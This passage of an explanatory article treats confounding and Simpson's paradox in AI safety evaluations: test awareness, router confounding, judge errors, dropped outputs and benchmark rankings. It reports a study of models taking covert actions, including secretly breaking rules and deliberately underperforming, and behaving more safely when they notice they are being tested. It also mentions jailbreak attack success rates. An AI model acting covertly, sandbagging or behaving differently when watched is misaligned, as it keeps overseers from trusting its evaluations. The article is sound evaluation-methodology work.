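Two extreme cases fit the original table equally well. In one, noticing a test has no effect on behaviour, and the remark only indicates that a task looks artificial. Removing the signs would then leave the rates at 9.2% for X and 16.4% for Y, so X would be the safer choice. In the other, all the tasks are equally hard, the remarks occur on a random selection of them, and behaviour differs between the rows only because of noticing the test. Removing the signs would then raise X's rate to 30% and Y's to 20%, so Y would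 be the safer choice.

Only an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested can separate them. The evaluators could run both methods on two versions of each task, one with signs of a test and one without, and compare all four overall rates. They could also keep the task the same and edit the model's written reasoning or change its internal activity while it works. In either case, they need to check that the change affected only awareness. A rewritten task may be harder as well as more realistic, and deleting a remark from the reasoning may not change the model's assessment of the situation.

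In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they concluded that it might explain part of the improvement.

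The fall from 13% to 0.4% is good evidence that the trained model took fewer covert actions in those tests, but it is uncertain how much of this improvement would remain after release. Splitting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test would not answer this, because training may have changed how often the model mentioned tests and on which tasks. The causal evidence is more useful, although the effect may differ in size between 2025 models and later ones.

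### Live traffic

After release, an overall rate can mislead for the opposite reason. Suppose a provider runs two models, and a router sends most conversations on risky topics to the more cautious one. The router uses the user's first message, so the topic is fixed before either model answers. The figures are again invented.

| | Cautious model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky topics | 240 unsafe of 8,000 (3%) | 60 unsafe of 1,000 (6%) |
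| Other topics | 2 unsafe of 2,000 (0.1%) | 18 unsafe of 9,000 (0.2%) |
| All conversations | 242 unsafe of 10,000 (2.42%) | 78 unsafe of 10,000 (0.78%) |

The cautious model gives unsafe answers half as often as the other model on both kinds of topic, but its overall unsafe rate is three times as high. The topic affects both which model is used and how likely an unsafe answer is. It therefore opens a back-door path, as sex does in the drug example, so trusting the raw overall rate would be a mistake here.

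Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality*, describe two equivalent corrections. The back-door adjustment weights each slice rate by the slice's share of all the data, which is direct standardization with a causal justification. Risky topics make up 45% of the 20,000 conversations, so the adjusted rates are

cautious model: 0.45 × 3% + 0.55 × 0.1% = 1.4%

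standard model: 0.45 × 6% + 0.55 × 0.2% = 2.8%

The second correction, inverse probability weighting, divides each conversation's weight by the probability that the router would send it to the model that received it. The cautious model received 8 in 9 of the risky conversations and 2 in 11 of the others, so each of its risky conversations counts 1.125 times and each of its others counts 5.5 times. The weighted total is 281 unsafe conversations out of 20,000, again 1.4%.

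Both corrections assume that the provider recorded everything that influenced the router. If the router also used an unlogged suspicion score based on the user's history, the cautious model may have received the more determined users within each topic. As Pearl notes, the right answer may then appear in neither the combined figures nor the separate ones.

#### Random assignment

The provider can avoid the problem by turning off the router for a random sample of users and randomly assigning each of them to one of the models. Nothing about the user then influences which model answers, so there is no back-door path through either recorded or unrecorded variables. With enough users, the raw overall rates in the example would be close to 1.4% and 2.8%.

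Fenton and colleagues warn that a hidden variable could still reverse the result of a randomized trial. In one of their examples, a random half of 800 people receive a drug. The drug does better among both men and women but worse in every combination of sex and age, because 320 of the 400 people who received it were young. They calculate that balancing 20 two-valued variables exactly would require over a million equal groups.

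Their arithmetic is right, but random assignment would almost never produce their data. Half of the 800 people were young, so about 200 of the 400 who received the drug should have been young too, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual count was 320, which is 17 standard deviations higher. Christensen makes the same point about the three-to-one splits in the original drug table. If 40 of the 80 patients had received the drug at random, the probability that at least 30 of them were men would be about 1 in 130,000. A randomized trial doesn't need exact balance, because the standard error already allows for the small imbalances that random assignment leaves in many variables, and these shrink as the trial grows.

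Lindley argues that the assignment needs only to have no plausible link to other causes, and that a lottery is just a convenient way to achieve this. He recommends checking the groups before the experiment and drawing again if they differ in some important respect. A provider could compare the two groups' languages, countries and past topics before switching on the models.

A provider that doesn't want to send half of all risky conversations to the less cautious model can run a separate lottery for each topic, sending perhaps 90% of risky conversations and 50% of the rest to the cautious model. This confounds the raw overall rates again, but the provider knows the correct weights because it chose the probabilities. Christensen similarly recommends randomizing and analyzing men and women separately in trials where recovery probably varies with sex.

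The trial should also assign users rather than individual requests, and keep each user with the same model. Users may rephrase a request after a refusal, so the model affects the mix of later requests, and assigning users lets the trial measure that effect. The model can also change the number of requests, so the provider should count unsafe answers per assigned user. Suppose 1,000 users of one model send 10,000 requests, many of them rephrased after a refusal, and receive 200 unsafe answers. Another 1,000 users of a second model send 5,000 requests and receive 150. The first model has the lower rate per request (2% against 3%) but causes more unsafe answers per user (0.20 against 0.15). Users who give up and leave must stay in the count, and so must every kind of outcome, since Mazaheri and colleagues show that omitting one kind can reverse even an adjusted result.

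### Choosing between the slices and the total

Before splitting results by a label, an evaluator should ask whether using the other method could have changed that label. If so, the evaluator should compare the methods' overall rates, measured on identical tasks or with randomly assigned users. If not, and the methods faced different shares of the label, the evaluator should compare the rates within each category or standardize them. The audit example is the exception to this second rule, because no method could change the label, but it depended on both the team and the difficulty of the prompt.

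The table applies the rule to five common labels.

| Label | Could the method change it? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | No, for a fixed prompt or a user's first message | Slice rates or standardized rates |
| Harm category of the request | No, if the labeller sees only the request | Slice rates or standardized rates |
| Conversation length | Yes, unless a script fixes the number of turns | Overall rate |
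| Topic of the answer | Yes, because the model can change the subject | Overall rate, or slices by the topic of the request |
| Compliance with the request | Yes | Overall rate, with refusals included |

A model's responses can affect which language or harm category a message is counted under. If users switch from English to Swahili after a refusal, a model that refuses more often will have more Swahili messages, and those messages will come from its most persistent users. Labeling the whole conversation by its first message avoids this. Similarly, a judge that sees the model's answer when it assigns the harm category may put a vague answer about explosives under chemistry and a detailed one under weapons.

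Compliance is the easiest of the five to misuse, because it seems natural to ask how harmful a model's answers are when it complies. Suppose two models get the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first complies with 100 and gives 50 unsafe answers, while the second complies with 500 and gives 100 unsafe answers. When the models comply, 50% of the first model's answers are unsafe, compared with 20% of the second's. But the first model gave half as many unsafe answers in total, probably because it refused all but the requests that were hardest to recognize as harmful. Its developers can use the 50% figure to see what kind of request still gets through, but it doesn't show that the second model is safer.

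## The case for comparing only on the same prompts

Comparing two teams' slice rates or standardized rates requires assuming that their prompts within each slice, such as Swahili, are equally hard. The strictest position is that evaluators should not rank two methods until both have answered the same prompts, which removes the need for that assumption. Each slice then has the same weight for both methods, so a method that is worse in every slice cannot look safer overall. But the weights can still become unequal after the test, depending on which answers evaluators count.

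Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when a difference between two attack success rates shows that one model is safer or one attack stronger. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Using identical prompts helps meet both conditions but doesn't guarantee either.

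### Comparable estimands

An evaluator who follows Chouldechova and colleagues defines the estimand before testing by specifying what counts as an unsafe answer, which requests matter, how often each occurs, and the attacker's knowledge and resources. The list of requests with their frequencies is the goal distribution. It is more detailed than a target mix, which fixes the share of Swahili prompts but not which requests they contain. If two teams draw prompts at random from the same goal distribution, they can compare their scores even when no prompt appears in both sets, because the sets differ only by chance. A shared list of prompts is therefore not strictly necessary, but it is the practical substitute when nobody has written down a goal distribution.

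Different goal distributions are acceptable for some claims. A model's rates of misbehavior on adult content and on crime are comparable if both come from real user requests and the claim is about how often the model misbehaves in use. If researchers wrote the two lists of prompts themselves, the rates may not be comparable, because one list may be much harder than the other.

Even when two methods are tested on the same requests, their success rates may not be comparable. In a published comparison on the model Llama 2 13B, one attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31. For each request, the first method generated 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The second method generated a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova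 and colleagues compare this to ranking two medical treatments by one's two-year survival rate and the other's three-year rate.

They also tested repetition without any attack by sending 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

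The number of attempts per prompt can change which model looks safer. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. The first has a 3% chance of an unsafe answer on every prompt. The second has a 40% chance on ten prompts and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, the first model has the lower expected rate of unsafe answers, 3% against 4%. With ten attempts, the first model gives at least one unsafe answer on about 26% of prompts, and the second on about 10%.

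*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal of this kind between two attack methods tested on the same 50 requests. Under the original settings, an attack that rephrased each request succeeded on 64% and one that used a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. When both were limited to five responses per request, the rephrasing attack succeeded on 16% and the fictional scenario on 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rephrasing attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole shift. Still, a comparison on the same prompts needs to state how many attempts it allowed, and should preferably report results for several numbers of attempts.

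### Judges that err differently on each model

A judge can misrank two models even when both answer the same prompts once. Write *r* for a model's true unsafe-response rate, *c* for the share of its unsafe answers that the judge catches, and *f* for the share of its safe answers that the judge wrongly calls unsafe. On average,

measured rate = *c* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system:

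0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

Dividing the prompts into slices wouldn't reveal the problem. If the judge makes the same errors in every language, the second system will look worse in every language and on every target mix.

A judge's errors can depend on how a model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as the style of an answer can raise a judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. A training method that taught a model to apologize more could therefore improve the model's score without making its answers safer. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The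 difference between the judges' verdicts varied by up to 24% even among four models derived from the same base model.

Large differences in safety seem to survive a change of judge better than small ones. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) holds the answers of six models fixed and rewords the judge's instructions in 12 ways. The models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the safest and least safe almost never did. Nguyen and colleagues saw larger changes among attacks. One attack, translating requests into languages with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a program that only looked for refusal phrases, and in 2.7% according to a judge model that read the answers. In 31 of 50 final responses they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. The order of the three models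 they attacked did not reverse, and the same model had the highest overall attack success rate under every judge.

The remedy is to have people check a sample of verdicts for each model separately. If they find *c* and *f*, the evaluator can solve the equation for *r*:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the first system in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 0.5. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand. If half of them were unsafe, the estimate of *c* would have a standard error of about six points. That is too imprecise to settle a close comparison, though it can reveal a badly skewed one.

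### What pairing gains

Testing both methods on the same prompts gives each category the same weight for both, and it also makes the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second student is better if both had taken the same exam.

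When two models answer the same prompts, the variance of the gap between their rates is

variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting gain in precision "free", because it needs no extra data. If the two variances are equal and the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, the variance of the gap falls by half. (Miller's own illustration puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

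Wang calculates how much pairing helps on a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each get about half of them right, an unpaired comparison can detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers per problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The earlier test for opposite strengths in methods A and C ignored the pairing and found gaps of 3.0 standard errors in English and 1.5 in Swahili. Suppose A also failed on all nine English prompts where C gave unsafe answers, and C also failed on all 30 Swahili prompts where A did. The methods then differ on only 18 English prompts and 10 Swahili ones. With the same slice rates, accounting for the pairing raises the gaps to 4.3 and 3.3 standard errors. The smaller squared gap rises from 2.2 to 11.1, well above the threshold of 2.71. If the two methods had never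 failed on the same Swahili prompt, the Swahili gap would be only 1.2 standard errors.

If the Swahili prompts are translations of the English ones, the standard error needs a further correction. A model that fails on a request in one language will often fail on it in the other, so 1,000 prompts contain less information than 1,000 separate requests. Miller reports this effect for 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping each problem with its translations gives 1.62.

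### When evaluators drop unusable outputs

A shared prompt list guarantees that each category has the same weight for both methods only if evaluators count every answer. In a new, invented example, two teams test methods A and B on the same 500 English and 500 Swahili prompts. The model trained with A often produces unusable output in Swahili, and the evaluators drop those outputs before calculating the rates.

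| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20 unsafe of 500 (4%) | 10 unsafe of 500 (2%) |
| Swahili | 30 unsafe of 100 (30%) | 100 unsafe of 500 (20%) |
| All usable outputs | 50 unsafe of 600 (8.3%) | 110 unsafe of 1,000 (11%) |
| Outputs dropped | 400 | 0 |

A is worse in both languages but looks safer overall. The evaluators chose the prompts carefully, and half of them are in Swahili. Swahili also makes up half of B's counted outputs but only a sixth of A's, because A's behaviour affected which of its outputs were counted.

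The fix is to keep the planned denominators. A has 50 known unsafe answers out of 1,000 prompts, so its unsafe rate is at least 5%. If all 400 dropped outputs were unsafe too, the rate would be 45%. B's 11% is within that range, so the results so far don't show which method is safer. The methods would tie if 60 of the dropped outputs, or 15%, were unsafe. A Swahili speaker could judge a random 100 of them. If 30 were unsafe, A's estimated overall rate would be 17%, and the sample's unsafe rate would be more than three standard errors above the 15% needed for a tie.

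How to count a missing output depends on why it is missing. If the estimand is the share of prompts that receive an unsafe answer, gibberish counts as safe because it helps nobody. If all 400 dropped outputs were gibberish, A would have the lower rate in Swahili, 6% against 20%, mainly because it is of little use in that language. Its developer should report both facts together. If the judge crashed or the connection failed, the missing answers may be as dangerous as the rest, and counting them as safe could make A look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction, scoring valid empty answers as harmless but excluding failed requests from the harm rates.

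Another fix is to compare the methods only on the prompts where both gave usable outputs, which are 500 in English and 100 in Swahili. Both methods again have the same weight on each language, but the Swahili prompts are limited to those A could handle. A's answers to them are its coherent ones, which are the most capable of doing harm. For Swahili, the result applies only to those 100 prompts and may not hold for the other 400.

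Unusable outputs concentrate in particular languages and models. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, labeled 53.8% of a Qwen model's answers in Odia and 40.4% in Malayalam as "ambiguous". Dropping those answers would remove more than half of the model's Odia results. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tests traditional Chinese fortune-telling rather than safety, shows how dropping invalid outputs can change a ranking. Kimi-K3 ranks first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third when invalid outputs count as wrong, but Qwen3.8-Max ranks first when only valid outputs count. The study presents the second ranking only as a check, because it depends on which requests each model completed.

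Some exclusions are harmless. In *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, a filter blocked the judge from scoring 300 of more than 62,000 outputs, and those 300 were spread evenly across models and languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) leaves out prompts that its translation program failed to translate. These exclusions depend only on the prompt, so both tested models lose the same items and the weights stay equal.

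### Precision and other ratios

Some scores have a denominator that depends on the system even when nobody drops any data. Many providers use a safety classifier, or guard, to flag messages as unsafe. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, so higher is better. Suppose guards G and H screen the same set of English and Swahili messages, and each flags 1,000.

| | Guard G | Guard H |
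|---|---|---|
| English | 90 correct of 100 flags (90%) | 720 correct of 900 flags (80%) |
| Swahili | 450 correct of 900 flags (50%) | 40 correct of 100 flags (40%) |
| All flags | 540 correct of 1,000 (54%) | 760 correct of 1,000 (76%) |

G has higher precision than the other guard in both languages but lower precision overall. Both guards receive the same messages, but a guard's overall precision weights each language by its share of that guard's flags. Most of G's flags are in Swahili, where both guards are less precise.

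The counts are more informative than the percentages. H catches 220 more unsafe messages than G and raises 220 fewer false alarms, so it did better on this list as a whole. But in Swahili, H catches only 40 unsafe messages, against 450 for G. The Swahili precision figures don't show this gap, but recall, the share of all unsafe messages that a guard flags, would. If the list contains 1,000 unsafe messages in each language, G's recall is 9% in English and 45% in Swahili, and H's is 72% and 4%. Both guards are tested on the same unsafe messages, so recall can't produce a full reversal on a shared list.

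Researchers in language processing have met a related problem in training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, study scores that divide one sum by another:

score = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ / Σᵢ *B*ᵢ

For accuracy, *A*ᵢ is 1 if the system is right about item *i*, and *B*ᵢ is 1 for every item, so the score is a plain average over items. For precision, *B*ᵢ is 1 only if the system flags the item, and the score for the whole set generally differs from the average of the single-item scores. Yuan and colleagues call this difference Simpson's bias. It matters because training programs usually optimize an average over items. The Dice coefficient, which combines precision and recall, is an extreme case. Its value for a single item, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero, is 1 if the system is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. Averaging those values gives roughly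 the accuracy, which researchers use the Dice coefficient to avoid when unsafe items are rare.

An evaluator comparing two systems needs to check whether *B*ᵢ depends on the system. It doesn't for recall, although recall isn't a plain average over all items either. It partly does for the Dice coefficient, because the denominator adds the number of flagged items, which depends on the system, to the number of truly unsafe ones. A full reversal is therefore possible with Dice.

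Tests of social bias can have the same weakness. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two groups was more likely to have made a toxic statement, and let them decline to answer. When the groups were men and women, a Llama 4 model never declined, while Qwen3.5-27B declined 84% of the time. A bias score based only on definite answers therefore covers every question for the Llama model but only about a sixth of them for the Qwen model. Counting refusals as fair would be no better, because Marcuzzi and colleagues found that how often a model declined was an unreliable guide to how biased its other answers were.

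### Objections to a shared list

A shared prompt list can become less useful as models improve or as developers train on it. If two models each give no unsafe answers to 500 prompts, those results can't rank them, and the true unsafe rate of either could still be as high as about 0.6%. Beyer and colleagues found that a model looks more robust when its developers train it on prompts from the test set or a similar one. They propose that maintainers release fresh prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. But earlier models then have no scores on the new prompts until someone tests them again.

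Keeping a prompt list secret protects it but prevents outsiders from using it. Beyer and colleagues note that developers have internal prompt sets much larger than the public ones, and calculate that key results in one developer's study would be statistically inconclusive on public prompts alone. An outside body could hold a secret list and run every developer's model on it. The models would still be compared on the same prompts, but readers would have to trust the body's choice of them.

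A more basic objection is that real attackers adapt their prompts to each model's answers, so different models receive different prompts. A list of prompts that broke one model is biased against that model, since a rival may have just as many weaknesses that those prompts don't test. Standard attack programs can also be unfair, though less obviously. Many search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase, and Beyer and colleagues point out that a model which normally agrees in other words will look safer than it is. They also describe a defence that was trained against one attack and held up fairly well against similar ones, but remained vulnerable to an attack that searched in a different way.

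Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions concern what is measured rather than the exact wording of the prompts, so a comparison can meet them with different prompts. Their example is a system deployed in Canada, where a test of toxic speech needs one definition but different prompts in English and French. For adaptive attacks, the evaluator can fix the list of harmful goals, the time and number of attempts allowed, and the rule for success, then assign red-teamers to models at random. The red-teamers will use different prompts on different models, and that difference is part of what the test measures. Every goal should stay in the denominator, whether or not anyone achieved it.

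The strict rule also adds work, because a researcher who tests a new method on new prompts has to run every older method on them too. Sometimes this is impossible, because companies withdraw old models and only the records remain.

### What a common subset can rescue

Two evaluations that used different prompt sets may still share some prompts, which an evaluator can find if the records list each prompt and its result. Suppose last year's model and this year's model each answered 1,000 prompts, and 300 appear in both sets. An evaluator can compare the models on those 300 using equal weights and paired differences. If the old answers were also saved, the same judge can score both models. The comparison is less precise than one on 1,000 shared prompts, and it applies only to the kinds of requests that the maintainers kept.

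The comparison can mislead if the maintainers chose the 300 shared prompts using one model's results. Suppose last year's model had a 10% chance of an unsafe answer on each of 1,000 prompts and failed on 100, and the maintainers kept only those 100 because they seemed difficult. The old model's recorded unsafe rate on the shared prompts is then 100%. A new model with a 20% chance on each prompt would give about 20 unsafe answers, so it would look five times safer even though it is twice as likely to give an unsafe answer. Rerunning the old model on the shared prompts would give a rate of about 10%, but this is impossible if the model has been withdrawn. Maintainers can prevent the problem by choosing the shared prompts at random or by the content of the request, without looking at the results of any model they plan to compare.

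A common core can be small. Beyer and colleagues cite research in which 100 carefully chosen questions reliably approximated models' scores on a knowledge test of more than 15,000. That test measured ability rather than safety, and a subset that predicts overall scores may still miss a weakness in one language. Beyer and colleagues recommend that new safety sets include a small, fixed subset for quick experiments and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

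Shared prompts can also help compare models on prompts that only one of them answered. Designers of school exams use item-response models to compare students who sat different papers. These models estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the questions that several students answered. In the simplest version, the ratio between two AI models' odds of an unsafe answer is the same on every prompt. Suppose an old model is unsafe on 10% of the shared prompts and a new one on 5%, so the old model's odds are 2.1 times as high. If the old model was unsafe on 30% of some harder prompts that the new model never saw, and those prompts are about as hard as each other, the estimate for the new model is about 17%.

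*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies a more flexible version, with a set of anchor prompts, to 61 configurations of language models. The ranking of the models changed only slightly when the reference language changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between versions. The list of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps between languages was less stable, and two versions overlapped by only 38% on average. Such estimates are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how a model will respond to a particular prompt. They can also fail badly if the new model has a weakness that the shared prompts don't test. For example, shared prompts that are all in English won't reveal that a model is unsafe in Swahili.

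If two evaluations have no prompts in common, the evaluator can fall back on reweighting both to a declared mix.

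## What published evaluations show

Clear published cases of a full reversal between two AI safety methods are hard to find. It is much easier to find masking, or changes of rank, in which models swap places when the evaluator looks at a different category or weights the categories differently. One reason is that studies of many models tend to give them all the same prompts, which rules out a full reversal if the evaluators count every answer and fix the categories in advance. Comparisons that combine scores from different sources are most at risk, and a reader can confirm a reversal in them only if both sources report the number of prompts and unsafe answers in each category.

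Searching for "Simpson's paradox" isn't much help for finding reversals, because writers also use the name for masking, where an average hides harm in only some categories. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), for example, examines whether training a model against one kind of bias worsens others. The combined results showed no such spillover. Separating them by context showed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The study calls this Simpson's paradox, but it is masking, because the harm appeared in only some contexts.

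Similar overall rates can also mask differences between models. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compares three models with overall unsafe-response rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. Their rates in individual harm categories differ markedly, so a developer who cares most about one category could clearly prefer one model.

Anyone who has the individual answers can check for reversals that the original evaluators did not look for. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, hosted at Stanford, covers 81 models' answers to 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. All the models were given the same requests, so splitting the results by type of harm could reveal masking but not a reversal. Mixing sources would be riskier, because the AIMS answers come from runs without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), while the original study tested each model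 under two system-prompt conditions. A reader who took one model's score from each source would be comparing different conditions as well as different models. The same problem arises when a developer compares a new model's score with one copied from an earlier report.

### The one-in-sixty estimate

A short calculation confirms Pavlides and Perlman's estimate that about one random table in sixty shows a full reversal, and it also shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose method A has unsafe-response rates *a*₁ and *a*₂ in two slices, and method B has *b*₁ and *b*₂. All four rates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Slice 1 makes up a share *p* of A's set and a larger share *q* of B's. If A is worse in both slices, it still has the better overall rate when

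*p*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*a*₂ − *b*₂) < (*q* − *p*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

The left side is the slice part of the gap, and the right side is the advantage that A gets from its mix. Integrating over all possible rates gives the probability that A is worse in both slices but better overall. The probability of the opposite case, with B worse in both slices but better overall, is the same. Together they give

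chance of a full reversal = (*q* − *p*)² / (12*q*(1 − *p*))

In the two-language example, Swahili makes up 10% of A's set and 70% of B's, so the chance of a reversal is 4.8%, or about one in 21. With shares of 45% and 55%, the chance is about one in 360, and with equal shares it is zero. Pavlides and Perlman treat every set of proportions in the table as equally likely, which makes shares near one half more common than extreme ones. Averaging the formula over shares distributed this way gives exactly 1/60.

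Some differences between real evaluations and random tables make reversals more likely, and others make them less likely. Two methods' rates in the same language are rarely independent, because a language that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Suppose the methods differ only slightly, both do far worse in Swahili, and the two teams chose their language mixes without regard to which method was better. Then the method with the easier mix will look better overall in almost every comparison. A method that is worse in both languages has about an even chance of having the easier mix, so nearly half of such comparisons would be full reversals.

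A full reversal is less likely when there are more slices. If each slice were independently and equally likely to favour either method, one method would lead in all ten slices in only about one comparison in 512. A full reversal would be rarer still, because the other method would also have to look safer overall. However, methods that differ greatly in safety may well rank the same way in every slice.

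### When models change places

Some of the most detailed evidence on how the mix of questions affects model rankings concerns ability rather than safety. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025, revised October 2026) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 existing tests with about 839,000 questions. A language model labels each question by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers used BenchHub to measure the accuracy of 15 models that anyone can download. In 29.5% of the 105 possible pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports.

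A pair of models that changes order between the two subjects cannot show a full reversal by subject, because neither model is worse in every subject. The other 70% of pairs keep the same order in both subjects. If one model in such a pair also led in the remaining subjects, testing the two on different mixes of subjects could produce a full reversal. Some of the changes in order are probably due to chance, since two models of nearly equal ability can easily swap places. The subject labels also contain errors, and were correct for about 87% of a validation set.

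The researchers then drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, 100 times each. They sampled at random, evenly across subject categories, and to match the subject mixes of two well-known evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Across the four methods, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English (at most 4.95) and 4.95 points in Korean (at most 7.25).

These shifts are large compared with the differences between similar models. Among English-language pairs whose overall scores were within five points, the median gap was 1.24 points. If two such models faced different mixes, the difference in mix could easily affect their scores more than the difference in ability. Still, the ranking remained largely intact. A model's score can move by several points without changing its rank if other models' scores move too.

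Tests with similar names may have very different mixes of subjects. More than half the questions in MMLU, a widely used English test of knowledge, are about the humanities and social sciences. In the Korean version, KMMLU, 76.1% of questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Suppose a model answers 60% of those technical questions correctly and 80% of all others, in both languages. It would score 64.8% on KMMLU and 74% on an English test with 30% technical questions, so it would look worse in Korean even though language made no difference.

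#### MMLU with three sets of weights

In a different analysis, Hait found that the order of 15 models on MMLU stayed the same under three sets of weights. The analysis used published results in which each model had answered about 14,000 questions under 100 prompt wordings. The first set of weights counted all 57 subjects equally, the second counted every question equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the top five models.

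| Model | Equal weight per subject | Equal weight per question | Extra weight for science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 79.7% | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% |
| Falcon-180B | 68.1% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.3% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.6% |

Giving science extra weight lowered these five scores by 2.1 to 3.3 points compared with weighting all subjects equally. The gap between any two models therefore changed by at most about 1.3 points. Neighbouring models in the table started at least 1.8 points apart, so the ranking of the five could not change.

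The BenchHub and MMLU results are compatible because they describe changes of different sizes. The MMLU analysis doubles the weight of 23 subjects, which raises their combined share from 40% to about 58% if all subjects start with equal weight. BenchHub's comparison of science with art and sports replaces one subject entirely with another. Some of the 15 models in the MMLU analysis also differed greatly in ability, and the leader was about ten points ahead of the second. A moderate change in the mix of subjects is unlikely to reorder models that far apart, but it could reorder close rivals with different strengths. For example, the top two models in BenchHub swapped places when the researchers chose questions to suit an English-language legal chatbot.

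#### Rankings from public votes

Public voting sites rank models on prompts that users choose. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two models and votes for the better answer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking partly reflects the interests of developers.

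The ranking also varied by topic. The rank correlation with the overall order was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and servers, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. Three Claude models outside the overall top 20 ranked in the top five for data processing. Another model, minimax-m1, rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. These are changes of rank, and they concern users' preferences rather than safety. The votes are also noisy. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases.

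In principle, voting sites can produce full reversals, because each model receives different prompts and opponents. Suppose one model beats strong opponents 40% of the time and weak ones 70%, while a second beats them 35% and 65% of the time. If 80% of the first model's opponents are strong but only 20% of the second's are, the first wins 46% of its contests and the second wins 59%. The second looks better overall, although it is worse against both kinds of opponent. LMArena's official ranking uses ratings that adjust for each opponent's strength, which should largely prevent this. The ratings don't correct for differences in topic, but random assignment of prompts would keep those small.

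### Twenty models on one safety test

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports safety scores by category for 20 commercial models. Contreras wrote ten policies on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy, and a program generated 25 prompts designed to make models break each one. An AI judge scored the answers in May and June 2025. Contreras removed the same 24 prompts for every model because the judge had scored the answers to them inconsistently. That left 20 to 25 prompts per category, with the same mix for all 20 models.

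The table converts the study's safe-answer rates for four models to unsafe-response rates, so lower is better. The average weights all ten categories equally.

| Model | Average | Best category | Median category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 0% | 14.7% | 59.1% |
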